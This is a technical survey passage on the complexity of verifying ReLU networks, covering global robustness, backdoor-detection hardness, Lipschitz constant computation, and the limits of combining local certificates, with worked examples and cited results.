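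### What the quantifiers determine

The 2026 paper by Wurm gives a more general reason why the extra input does not change the class. It uses the language of real addition, whose formulas compare sums of real variables with rational coefficients and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Multiplying two variables is not allowed. A ReLU unit with input z and output y fits this language:

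(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0)

Joining one such formula per unit gives a description of the whole network whose length is proportional to the network's size. A property of the network can then be written as a sentence that puts "for all" or "there exists" in front of such a formula.

In 1985, Eduardo Sontag proved that the pattern of these quantifiers determines how hard such sentences are to decide. Consecutive quantifiers of the same type form one block, and the number of blocks gives the level in the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes. At the first level, a single "there exists" block gives NP and a single "for all" block gives co-NP. At the second, "there exists" followed by "for all" gives Σ₂ᵖ, and the reverse order gives Π₂ᵖ. Cucker and Koiran (1994), in *Computing over the reals with addition and order*, found a related equivalence between quantifying over real numbers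 and quantifying over 0 and 1, which helps explain why problems about continuous inputs fall into classes designed for discrete ones.

Local robustness has the form "for all x′", and global robustness has the form "for all x and x′". Both have one block of quantifiers, because two inputs of d numbers each are logically the same as one input of 2d numbers. The values of the hidden units don't add a block either, since the inputs determine them. The guess-and-check procedure above is the one-block case of Sontag's theorem.

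Other properties of pairs of runs are in co-NP for the same reason. Wurm proves that checking non-interference and checking monotonicity are both co-NP-complete. Non-interference requires that the secret part of an input never affects the output, and monotonicity requires that raising a given input never lowers the output. Checking injectivity, the property that different inputs always give different outputs, is also co-NP-complete (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*).

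Adding a "there exists" in front of the "for all" does raise the problem's level in the polynomial hierarchy. A backdoored image classifier behaves normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixel values, that makes it choose the attacker's target class. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether there exists a patch such that all images containing it are assigned the target class. Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the patch's pixel values come from a finite list. No method can then solve the problem with polynomially many robustness queries unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which researchers do not expect.

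That proof reuses the 3-SAT network and needs the finite list. If the patch could take any real value, an attacker could set a variable to ½, which makes both the variable and its negation false. No Boolean assignment can do that, so the translation from formulas would fail. The real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but it is an open question whether it is complete for that class.

Because of the order of quantifiers, asking whether at least one input is locally robust may be harder than asking whether every input is. The question about every input is a co-NP question, while the question about at least one has the form "there exists x such that for all x′". Wurm places the complement of the second question, whether a network is robust nowhere, in Π₂ᵖ, but it is not known to be complete for that class and may turn out to be easier. Checking that a margin-based guarantee is not vacuous requires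 only "there exists", because one input with a large enough margin is sufficient.

### Equal class, unequal size

Assuming P ≠ NP, a co-NP-completeness proof rules out an algorithm that solves every query in polynomial time. It does not give the running time of any particular query, and it does not distinguish the difficulty of a query from that of a polynomially larger translation. Researchers used to make more specific predictions by also assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number n of variables. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, and Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly exp(n/√log n).

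Verifiers gain nothing from OpenAI's algorithm for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any formula that fits in a computer's memory. The co-NP-completeness results still hold because they never depended on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but the argument that hard queries must take fully exponential time no longer holds.

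In practice, running time varies widely between queries, even with the same network and radius. Katz and colleagues checked local output stability at five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, using a radius of 0.018 and allowing each logit to change by less than 0.03. The property held at all five. On one machine, the solver took between 400 and 934 seconds at four of the inputs and 38,161 seconds, more than ten hours, at the other. When they tightened the limit on logit change to 0.01, the solver found a violation at that input in five seconds.

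A global query makes such a search larger in several ways. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, and two copies have at most 2^(2N). For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 units, these limits are about 10⁹⁰ and 10¹⁸⁰. The gap can be even wider in practice. If only 20 of the 300 units are unstable in the ball around one input, a local verifier has to consider at most about a million patterns, while a global one may have to consider the patterns of nearly all 600 units in the two copies.

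These limits are pessimistic for networks with few inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, and 300 hyperplanes divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 20 billion pieces. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 300 units therefore has at most that many patterns. Two copies with separate inputs have at most the square of that number, about 4 × 10²⁰. Requiring the inputs to be close removes many combinations, since a unit can be on in one copy and off in the other only if both inputs lie near its hyperplane.

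The number of inputs therefore matters as well as the number of units. For one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs d, the number of pieces grows roughly like N^d, which is polynomial in N, but the exponent rises with d. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give evidence that verification time must also have an exponent that grows with d. They prove that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in d, even for two-layer networks. Under a standard assumption, this rules out any algorithm whose running time is some function of d times a fixed-degree polynomial in the network's size. The assumption is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the refutation does not settle whether it holds. Global queries double d, from 5 to 10 for ACAS Xu and from 3,072 to 6,144 for CIFAR-10.

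These differences are reflected in the network sizes that tools can handle. In 2017, the solver of Katz and colleagues could verify local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness for only a few dozen. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues reported that local tools could handle thousands of neurons, while the previous verifier for confidence-based global robustness could handle 15 ReLU units. Their own tool reached 500 by using approximations that make it incomplete. Fukuda and colleagues also accept incompleteness in their branch-and-bound method for output stability, although membership in co-NP means a complete search is always possible in principle.

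### Definitions outside the theorem

Wurm's theorem concerns output stability, but the 3-SAT network can also be used to prove hardness under the margin-based definition of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen. Let class A have a constant logit of 2.5, and let the output of the three-clause network be the logit of class B. Class A wins by 2.5 at the all-½ point, and class B wins at (1, 0, 0) with a logit of 3. If the formula had no satisfying assignment, A would win everywhere. Checking robustness at a given margin is therefore co-NP-hard. The problem is also in co-NP, because the definition uses one "for all" block and only linear comparisons of logits.

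The complexity of queries based on softmax confidence is harder to determine. With two classes, a margin of 2.5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.92, so the same example shows that asymmetric confidence-based robustness is co-NP-hard at τ = 0.9. With more classes, confidence depends on a sum of exponentials, which real addition cannot express. The guess-and-check procedure then no longer ends in a linear program, so the proof of membership in co-NP does not apply.

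The ℓ2 norm causes a similar problem, because the condition that two inputs lie within ε of each other becomes quadratic. In 2024, Wurm extended the hardness of local robustness to ℓ2 but noted that the membership proof fails. Membership may still hold. Once the on-off pattern is fixed, finding the closest pair of inputs that breaks the output limit is a convex quadratic program, which known algorithms solve exactly in polynomial time. The pair's distance can then be compared with ε, so global output stability in ℓ2 very probably stays in co-NP. In 2026, Wurm proved a comparable result for a privacy property, which asks whether all inputs leading to a given set of outputs lie within a certain ℓ2 distance of one another.

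Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function has a larger effect. *Iterated Narrow Networks* notes that exact verification then falls outside the classical complexity classes, although allowing a small numerical tolerance leads back to problems that are hard in the usual sense. The theorem also does not cover definitions based on the fraction of inputs that are robust, because these require a count instead of a yes-or-no answer. Wurm expects the counting versions of such problems to be complete for #P, the class of problems that count solutions, but has not proved it.

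## Computing the global Lipschitz constant

With an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, we can certify robustness at any input from its margin, the gap between the top logit and the next highest. Suppose the difference between any two logits has a Lipschitz constant of at most L. At an input with margin m, a change of size r can shrink the top logit's lead over any other by at most Lr, so the class stays the same under any change smaller than m/L. If L instead bounds the Lipschitz constant of each individual logit, the safe distance is m/(2L).

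Once L has been computed, certifying a new input requires only one run of the network and one division, whereas a local verifier has to analyse a new ball for every input. L also gives a global guarantee, because every input with a margin above Lε is robust at radius ε.

An overestimate of L is safe, but if it is ten times the true constant, every certified radius is ten times smaller than it could be. An underestimate makes some certificates false. Sampling many inputs and taking the steepest slope among them is therefore not enough, because the sample can miss the function's steepest slope.

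### The product of layer norms

The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a change in its input. ReLUs never stretch a change, so the network cannot stretch one by more than the product of these factors. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, compute the ℓ2 norm of each layer by repeated multiplication, which is fast even for large convolutional layers.

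For the small two-input network from the first section, the product of the layer norms is larger than the true Lipschitz constant. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. In ℓ∞, an input change of size 1 can alter either value by 2, so the layer's norm is 2. The output layer adds the two hidden units, so its norm is also 2. The product is therefore 4, but the true constant is 2. For the output to rise by 4, both first-layer values would have to rise by 2 together. No change of size 1 can achieve this, because x₁ + x₂ rises by 2 only when both inputs rise by 1, which leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged. At (0.9, 0.2), where the margin is 0.8, the product gives a certified radius of 0.2 instead of 0.4.

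In ℓ2, both layers have norm √2, and the product of the norms, 2, is exact for this network because a step along x₁ raises both hidden values equally, and the output layer is most sensitive to equal rises. The ℓ2 product can also be too large, for instance when two units are never active at the same time. The network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) computes |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, but its layer norms are again both √2, so their product is 2.

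These errors multiply with depth. The ℓ2 product is exact only if the input change that each layer stretches most leaves the ReLUs in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much the product overestimates the Lipschitz constant in an idealised network, where these directions are random and each layer stretches one direction far more than any other. Even when the active units are chosen to maximise the overall stretch, each set of ReLUs reduces it by a factor of about π. A network with five layers of weights has four sets of ReLUs, so the product is too high by a factor of roughly 100. Trained layers are not random and usually stretch several directions strongly, so this figure does not apply directly to real networks.

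The same paper introduces SeqLip, a method that lowers the bound by searching, between each pair of adjacent layers, for the on-off pattern that aligns them best. It can try every pattern when a layer has at most 20 units. For larger layers it uses gradient ascent, which came within 1% of the best pattern in the cases where the best one could be computed. But if gradient ascent misses the best pattern, the value it returns is too low, so for large layers SeqLip gives an estimate rather than a certified bound.

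### Finding the steepest region

Froese and colleagues give a short proof that the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network on a box equals the largest gradient norm in any linear region. The line between any two inputs crosses finitely many regions, and the output changes no faster in any of them than in the steepest region. The gradient norm is the Euclidean length if input changes are measured in ℓ2, and the sum of absolute values if they are measured in ℓ∞. In the small network, the gradient is (2, 0) where x₁ is greater than x₂ and (1, 1) where x₁ is smaller, so the constant is 2 in both norms.

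Computing the global Lipschitz constant requires only one copy of the network, because the constant bounds how much the output can change between inputs at any distance. Verifying output stability at a fixed radius, which is co-NP-complete, requires comparing two runs of the network.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, search for the steepest region with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. These variables record which units are on, and linear conditions describe the network's output and gradient. "Local" means that the user chooses the input region, which can be the whole input box. Their tool, LipMIP, computes exact constants in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and gives a valid upper bound if it stops early. They think it is unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers, but they use its exact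 values to measure the errors of faster methods.

Standard software can return incorrect gradients for ReLU networks. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. The machine-learning library PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at x = 0 because it treats the slope of a ReLU at 0 as 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors cannot occur in networks whose units switch at hyperplanes in general position, a condition that almost all networks meet.

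### Exact and approximate computation are both hard

Scaman and Virmaux proved in 2018 that computing the exact ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks (one hidden layer and an output layer). Their proof reduces a known NP-hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a cube, to computing this constant. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the constant for every network.

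Even a rough estimate is hard to compute. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant within a factor of N^(1−c), for any constant c above 0, where N is the size of the network's description. Their proof relates these constants to the largest independent set in a graph, meaning the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. It uses the hypothesis only to establish that large independent sets are hard to approximate. David Zuckerman had already proved in 2006 that this approximation is NP-hard, so assuming P ≠ NP is enough, and Froese and colleagues restate the 2020 result as NP-hardness.

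For three-layer networks, the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to approximate within any factor. The proof uses the fact that deciding whether a two-layer network f ever has a positive output is NP-hard. Adding one more ReLU gives the three-layer network max(0, f(x)). If f is never positive, this network outputs 0 everywhere and has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Otherwise its constant is positive. An estimate within any factor must be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would reveal whether f is ever positive. The argument does not work for two layers, because a polynomial-time test can tell whether a two-layer network is 0 everywhere.

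All these theorems concern the worst case. But the product of norms can be reasonably close to the true Lipschitz constant for a particular network, especially one trained to have a small constant.

### Networks with few inputs

NP-hardness proofs usually need networks with many inputs, so low-dimensional networks could be easier. They are, as long as the number of layers is also small. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists all the linear regions layer by layer:

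1. The hyperplanes of the n units in the first hidden layer divide the d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d regions.
2. Within each region, the inputs to the next layer's units are linear, so these units divide the region in the same way.
3. After the last hidden layer, the algorithm computes the gradient in every region and keeps the largest norm.

For ℓ layers, counting the output layer, the running time is about n^((ℓ−1)d), which is polynomial for any fixed ℓ and d. A network with 300 units in one hidden layer has at most about 20 billion regions with five inputs, and at most 45,151 with two. The ACAS Xu networks also have five inputs and 300 units, but the units are in six layers of 50, and the same reasoning gives a limit of about 10³⁸ regions.

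The difficulty is that d appears in the exponent of n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time g(d) · N^c, where N is the input size, g is any function of d, and c is a constant independent of d. For a network with n = 300 units, 2^d · n² grows from about 3 million at d = 5 to 92 million at d = 10, while n^d grows from about 2 × 10¹² to 6 × 10²⁴.

Froese and colleagues prove that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is W[1]-hard in d for two-layer networks, and that approximating it within any factor is W[1]-hard in d for three-layer networks. W[1]-hardness is evidence that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists. The standard W[1]-hard problem is to find a clique, a set of k vertices that are all connected to one another, with k as the parameter. A fixed-parameter algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for clique, and none exists if FPT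 ≠ W[1].

Their proof for two-layer networks uses a network with only k + 1 inputs to encode the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains a clique with one vertex of each colour. Each colour has its own input, and each vertex has its own whole number, chosen so that the sum of two vertices' numbers identifies the pair. For each colour, some ReLUs produce a narrow spike wherever that colour's input is close to the number of one of its vertices. For each pair of colours, other ReLUs produce a spike wherever the sum of the two colours' inputs is close to the sum of the numbers of two vertices joined by an edge. This gives T = k + k(k − 1)/2 spike functions, which can all be positive at once only if the clique exists.

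The last input shifts all the others together, so the slope in its direction depends on how many spike functions are rising. The Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if the clique exists and at most 8T² − 8 if it doesn't. For k = 3, these bounds are 288 and 280.

The relative gap shrinks quickly, to about 0.03% at k = 10. An algorithm accurate to within 1% could not tell these cases apart. This proof therefore does not rule out such an algorithm, whose estimates would be almost as useful for certificates as the exact constant.

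Froese and colleagues prove that if depth is unlimited, approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. The network in their proof extracts one digit of the input per layer, so one real number can encode many separate choices.

### Convex networks

*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a convex network is hard to compute, although convex functions are easy to minimise. This is true even for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and an output that sums the hidden units. The Lipschitz constant of such a network is the length of the longest vector obtainable by adding some of the units' weight vectors. The small two-input network is an example. Its weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have length √2, and their sum (2, 0) has length 2, so its Lipschitz constant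 is 2.

With n units there are 2ⁿ possible sums. Deciding whether any of them reaches a given length is NP-complete and W[1]-hard in d, even if all weights are integers and each unit uses at most nine inputs. Earlier hardness proofs relied on positive and negative output weights cancelling, which cannot happen in these networks.

The choice of norm matters more for convex networks than for general ones. Froese and colleagues show that for convex networks of any depth with d inputs, finding the ℓ∞ constant takes 2^d linear programs, one for each combination of signs in the gradient. That is 32 programs for five inputs, but far too many for an image. The ℓ1 constant takes 2d programs. The ℓ2 norm does not break down into a finite list of linear cases like this.

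Approximation in ℓ2 is still practical for these convex networks when d is small. Froese and colleagues cite an algorithm by Cao and colleagues whose running time grows as (1/η)^((d−1)/2), where η is the relative error. For an error of 1%, this factor is 10,000 with five inputs but 10²⁰ with 21. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that, unless FPT = W[1], no deterministic algorithm has a running time bounded by a function of d multiplied by a fixed polynomial in the network's size and 1/η.

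### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) implies FPT ≠ W[1], which in turn implies P ≠ NP. The refutation of ETH in October 2026 therefore does not refute the two weaker assumptions. The refutation is secure. Anthropic formalised its proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler proof appeared a month later.

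| Result | Assumption it needs | Still supported? |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time exact algorithm, two layers, ℓ2 (Scaman and Virmaux) | P ≠ NP | Yes |
| No polynomial-time approximation within N^(1−c), ℓ1 and ℓ∞ (Jordan and Dimakis) | P ≠ NP (originally stated under ETH) | Yes |
| No polynomial-time approximation within any factor, three layers (Froese and colleagues) | P ≠ NP | Yes |
| No fixed-parameter algorithm in d, exact for two layers or approximate for three (Froese and colleagues) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Yes |
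| No algorithm in time g(d) · N^o(d) (Froese and colleagues) | ETH | No |
| No fixed-parameter exact algorithm for convex networks, ℓ2 (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana) | FPT ≠ W[1] | Yes |
| No algorithm in time g(d) · N^o(d/log d) for convex networks, ℓ2 (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana) | ETH | No |

The notation N^o(d) means that the exponent grows more slowly than d. This bound had implied that listing the linear regions was essentially the best possible method for a fixed number of layers. FPT ≠ W[1] rules out only exponents that stay constant as d grows, so an algorithm that takes time N^√d remains possible. With 100 inputs, its exponent would be 10 instead of 100.

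Nobody has found such an algorithm, and a bound can be true even if its proof no longer holds, as Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The N^o(d) bound derives from the difficulty of finding cliques, and the known methods for finding them are still slow. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) cites a running time of n^(ωk/3) for finding a clique of size k in a graph with n vertices, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Since ω is at most 9/4, the running time's exponent is at most 0.75k, but it still grows in proportion to k.

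Researchers have proposed other assumptions to replace ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) argues for the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is older and weaker than ETH and generally gives less precise bounds. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, also discusses Stefan Szeider's k × k Clique Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if a graph's vertices form a k × k grid, finding a clique with one vertex in each row takes as long as trying all k^k choices, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to do better on such graphs in general. According to Molter, the hypothesis would again rule out finding k-cliques in time g(k) · n^o(k). The N^o(d) bound for Lipschitz constants would then hold again too, because the network that encodes a clique problem has only one more input than the clique has vertices.

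## Why certificates at single points do not add up

A Lipschitz constant covers every input at once, but it is hard to compute exactly, and upper bounds that are quick to compute are often loose. Local verifiers are much more precise, but running one on many inputs can fail to prove global robustness in three ways. The certified balls usually leave gaps. If the balls cover the whole domain, some contain part of the decision boundary, and no verifier can certify those. Even where every ball is certified, two inputs that are close together can lie in different balls and have different classes.

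### Gaps between certified balls

Most evaluations certify balls around test images. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) found that the two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in ℓ∞ distance. Their MNIST experiments use radii of at most 0.1, so no two balls touch. A ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with side 0.2, which fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the box of all possible images. Certifying all 10,000 test images would therefore cover at most about one part in 10⁵⁴⁴ of the box.

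A proof for one ball does not constrain the network outside it, and in practice violations do occur between the certified balls. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compared their analysis of all inputs at once with a method that checks local robustness at images from a dataset. Both methods look for the largest margin at which an allowed change can still flip the class. The margins found by analyzing all inputs were 9.2 times as large on average, but that analysis also includes images of noise.

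### How many balls fill the box

The covering number of a set at radius r is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain the set. For the box [0,1]^d in the ℓ∞ norm, it is k^d, where k is 1/(2r) rounded up to a whole number.

The box can be covered with k^d balls, because cutting each axis into k equal intervals splits it into k^d cubes of side 1/k, which is at most 2r, so each cube fits inside one ball. Fewer balls cannot cover the box, because it contains k^d points that are all more than 2r apart, and no ball of radius r can contain two of them. These points come from placing k evenly spaced points on each axis, from 0 to 1, and taking every combination. Neighbouring points on an axis are 1/(k − 1) apart, which is more than 2r because k − 1 is less than 1/(2r).

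| Input space | Inputs (d) | Radius (r) | Balls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five inputs scaled to [0,1] | 5 | 0.05 | 10⁵ |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 5⁷⁸⁴, about 10⁵⁴⁸ |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 16³⁰⁷², about 10³⁶⁹⁹ |

At one second per ball, the five-input case takes about 28 hours on one processor, and engineers have tiled the input space of a real aircraft network. For images, no conceivable computer could finish. Halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by roughly 2^d, where d is the number of inputs. That factor is 32 for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for MNIST's 784.

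In the ℓ2 norm, balls do not pack neatly into a box, so the exact covering number is generally unknown. Comparing volumes gives a lower bound. An ℓ2 ball of radius r has volume π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. The balls in a cover must have a total volume of at least 1, so their number is at least

Γ(d/2 + 1) / (π^(d/2) r^d)

Cutting the box into cubes whose diagonals are at most 2r gives an upper bound. This takes √d/(2r) intervals per axis, rounded up. With five inputs and a radius of 0.05, the covering number is between about 608,000 and 6.4 million. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, it is between about 10⁴³⁹⁰ and 10⁵³⁷⁰.

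### Cells on the decision boundary

A complete cover is possible when there are few inputs, but verification will fail on some of its pieces. The two-input network from the first section has a decision boundary that runs up the line x₁ = 0.5 to the centre of the square and then diagonally to the top left corner. A grid of 100 cells, each with side 0.1, covers the square. The vertical part of the boundary follows a grid line, but the diagonal part passes through the middle of five cells. These cells contain both classes, so no verifier can prove that the class is constant in them.

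In a grid ten times finer, the diagonal passes through 50 of 10,000 cells. The share of mixed cells falls from 5% to 0.5%, but their number rises tenfold. With d inputs, the same refinement multiplies the number of mixed cells by roughly 10^(d−1).

A finer grid also does not help with inputs that are close to the boundary. In the small network, 28% of the square lies within 0.1 of the boundary in ℓ∞, and none of those inputs can be locally robust at any radius above 0.1. The workable definitions of global robustness exclude this strip through abstention or a threshold.

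### Close pairs in different cells

The other 95 cells of the coarse grid each contain a single class if ties go to A and each shared edge belongs to the cell on its right or above it. Suppose a verifier proves this for all 95. The inputs (0.49, 0.05) and (0.51, 0.05) lie in neighbouring cells on either side of the line x₁ = 0.5. Logit A is 0.98 at the first and 1.02 at the second, so the network classifies them as B and A, although they are only 0.02 apart. The pair therefore violates global robustness even though all 95 proofs are correct.

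A confidence threshold does not remove the problem, because multiplying both logits by 1,000 would leave every class unchanged but give both inputs a margin of 20, and so a confidence of almost 1. Athavale and colleagues warned in 2026 that a global verifier misses pairs of inputs on opposite sides of a split if it divides its input box into pieces that do not overlap, so their own tool makes the pieces overlap.

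Straddling pairs are also common, because two inputs share a cell only if they fall in the same interval on every axis. With the five-input grid from the table and ε = 0.05, only 27% of pairs within ε of each other share a cell. With the MNIST grid and ε = 0.1, the chance that such a pair shares an interval is about 0.79 for a single pixel, but less than one in 10⁸⁰ for all 784 pixels. Proofs that compare inputs only within a cell would therefore miss most of these pairs on the first grid and almost all of them on the second.

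### A lower bound on local queries

A verifier that can make only local queries must cover the box, however well it chooses its balls. Suppose each query consists of an input and a radius of at most r, and returns whether the classifier is robust in that ball and which class it predicts there. Proving global robustness can then take as many queries as the covering number, as the following argument shows.

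1. Give the verifier a classifier that puts every input in class A. This classifier satisfies even the plain definition, and every query returns "robust, class A".
2. Suppose the verifier stops after fewer queries than the covering number and declares the classifier globally robust. Some point p then lies outside all the balls it asked about. Because there are finitely many balls and each includes its own edge, a small ball around p lies outside them too.
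3. Build a second classifier that gives class B close to p and class A everywhere else. A ReLU network can do this with a constant logit of 1 for A and a narrow spike of height 2 at p for B.
4. Every query returns the same answer for both classifiers, so the verifier also declares the second one globally robust, which is false.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help, because every answer is the same. The limit on the radius matters, since a single ball of radius 0.5 would cover the whole box.

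The argument applies only to verifiers that rely on local queries. A verifier that reads the weights would detect the units that produce the spike, and it can prove robustness on infinitely many balls with one argument. In the small network, for example, logit A is at least 2x₁ everywhere. Every input in the rectangle where x₁ is above 0.6 therefore stays in class A when its coordinates change by up to 0.1, because logit A stays above 1.

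Verifying the whole domain at once can take far less work than certifying it ball by ball. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proved the asymmetric confidence-based property for a HAR network with 561 inputs, at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.99, in 2.5 seconds. Covering the network's domain, [−1,1]⁵⁶¹, with balls of radius 0.01 would take 10¹¹²² balls. Verifiers that read the weights still face co-NP-hardness, but that is a separate obstacle from the number of balls.

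### When local proofs do combine

Two inputs in a straddling pair must have the same class if the certified balls overlap enough. Suppose balls of radius r cover the domain, and the class at each centre is certified out to radius r + ε. Any input x lies within r of some centre, so any x′ within ε of x lies within r + ε of the same centre. Both inputs are then inside one certified ball, so they have the same class.

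The number of queries is still the covering number at radius r, but the larger balls make each query harder and cause more of them to fail. With a complete verifier, a ball fails only if its centre is within about r + ε of the boundary, so the guarantee covers every input more than about 2r + ε from the boundary. In the small network with ε = 0.1, 61 of the 100 grid cells pass, while 72% of the square lies outside the strip around the boundary. With 10,000 cells, 71% of the square passes.

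A Lipschitz bound L on the differences between logits can replace the local verifier. A centre whose margin exceeds L(r + ε) keeps its class out to radius r + ε, so checking each centre takes only one run of the network. The grid adds to the Lipschitz bound a precomputed map of where the robust inputs are.

The result then depends on how tight L is. For the small network in ℓ∞, the same 61 cells pass with the true constant, 2, but only 28 pass with the product of layer norms, 4. In general, certifying a region where every margin is greater than m requires balls of radius just under m/L − ε, so it takes about (1/(2(m/L − ε)))^d runs. If m is below Lε, no grid is fine enough.

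*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) illustrates how loose L can be. For eight of nine sample inputs, Lipschitz bounds on small regions gave certified radii about five to seven times as large as a simple global bound did, and for the ninth the radius was 32 times as large. Dividing the radius by five multiplies the number of balls by about 3,000 with five input dimensions, and by about 10⁵⁴⁸ for MNIST.

Some properties proved on each cell hold over the whole box even if the cells do not overlap. If a network's logits have a Lipschitz constant of at most L within each cell, the same bound holds over the whole box, because logits are continuous and cannot jump at the edge of a cell. Similarly, the steepest linear region of a ReLU network sets the constant for the whole network. The predicted class can jump at the edge of a cell, which is why proofs of constant class need the extra ε. Properties of a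 single run also need no overlap, because each run has one input, which lies in one cell.

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, used a single-run property for a network that estimates a camera's position from an image of a road. The images have 1,024 pixels, but the position has only two coordinates, a sideways offset from −40 to 40 units and a viewing angle from −60° to 60°. They divided the space of positions, rather than the space of images, into 960,000 square tiles of side 0.1. For each tile, they calculated the range of values each pixel could take, and a solver found the largest and smallest outputs for images within those ranges. They then bounded the error by comparing these outputs with the true positions in the tile.

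Every position lies in some tile, so the largest error bounds over all tiles hold for every position: 12.66 units for the offset and 7.13° for the angle. The largest offset error found by sampling was 9.12 units, so the offset bound is not very loose. The solver took about 15 hours on 40 processors. The offset bound also limits pairs of inputs, because if the true offsets of two positions differ by t units, their estimates differ by at most 25.32 + t units.

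The guarantee requires an exact model of how the world produces images, here an idealised road with flat shading and a featureless sky. It covers only images that this model can produce, and Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to tell whether a given image is one of them.

### Using fewer or cheaper pieces

A uniform grid uses more cells than necessary far from the boundary. Adaptive splitting, as in branch and bound, divides a cell only if its proof fails. In the small network, with ε = 0.1, the single rectangle where x₁ is at least 0.6 replaces 40 grid cells. But large cells are harder to analyse because more ReLUs are unstable over them. Yang and Rinard tried five tile sizes, and the total time was lowest at a side length of 0.2. Smaller tiles took longer overall because there were more problems to solve, and larger ones because each problem was slower to solve.

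For a closely related task, we know how much adaptive splitting can save. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) studies algorithms that can evaluate a function f but not look inside it, and that are given an upper bound L on its Lipschitz constant. They must find the maximum of f and certify the answer to within η. If f is a rival class's logit minus the predicted class's, a certified maximum below zero proves that the rival's logit is always lower.

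Their algorithm evaluates f at the centre of each cell and adds the most that f could rise elsewhere in the cell. It then splits the cell with the highest resulting bound, and repeats until that bound is within η of the best value found. Up to constants, the number of evaluations is at most

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + η)^d

Regions where f is far below its maximum add little to this integral. On the box [−1,1]⁵ with η = 0.01, the integral is about 400 if f(x) = −‖x‖∞, which falls steadily from a single peak, and about 3 × 10¹¹ if f is constant. The constants grow exponentially with d, so these figures show only how much the shape of f matters.

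Bachoc and colleagues also prove that no certified algorithm, even one designed for f, can do much better when L is strictly above the true constant. Their proof places a bump in a region without evaluations, like the spike above, except that the bump's slope cannot exceed L. For a constant function, one evaluation is enough to find the maximum, but certifying it takes about (L/η)^d evaluations.

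Adaptive splitting also loses its advantage if every input coordinate matters. Halving every side of a cell creates 2^d smaller cells, which for MNIST is 10²³⁶ after one round.

Verifying many balls together takes less computation per ball than verifying each one separately. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's tool BaVerLy groups inputs of the same class that activate similar sets of ReLUs. It analyses each ball separately through the early layers, then solves one joint problem for the remaining layers. If the joint proof fails, the solver identifies a ball that may not be robust. BaVerLy then checks that ball alone and continues with the others.

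The early layers have to be analyzed separately for each image. A box drawn around a whole group of images at the input included too many unrelated images, and the tool proved at most two of 100 balls robust in ten hours. BaVerLy reached a verdict on all 98 correctly classified images in that set in 1.36 hours and proved 95 of them robust.

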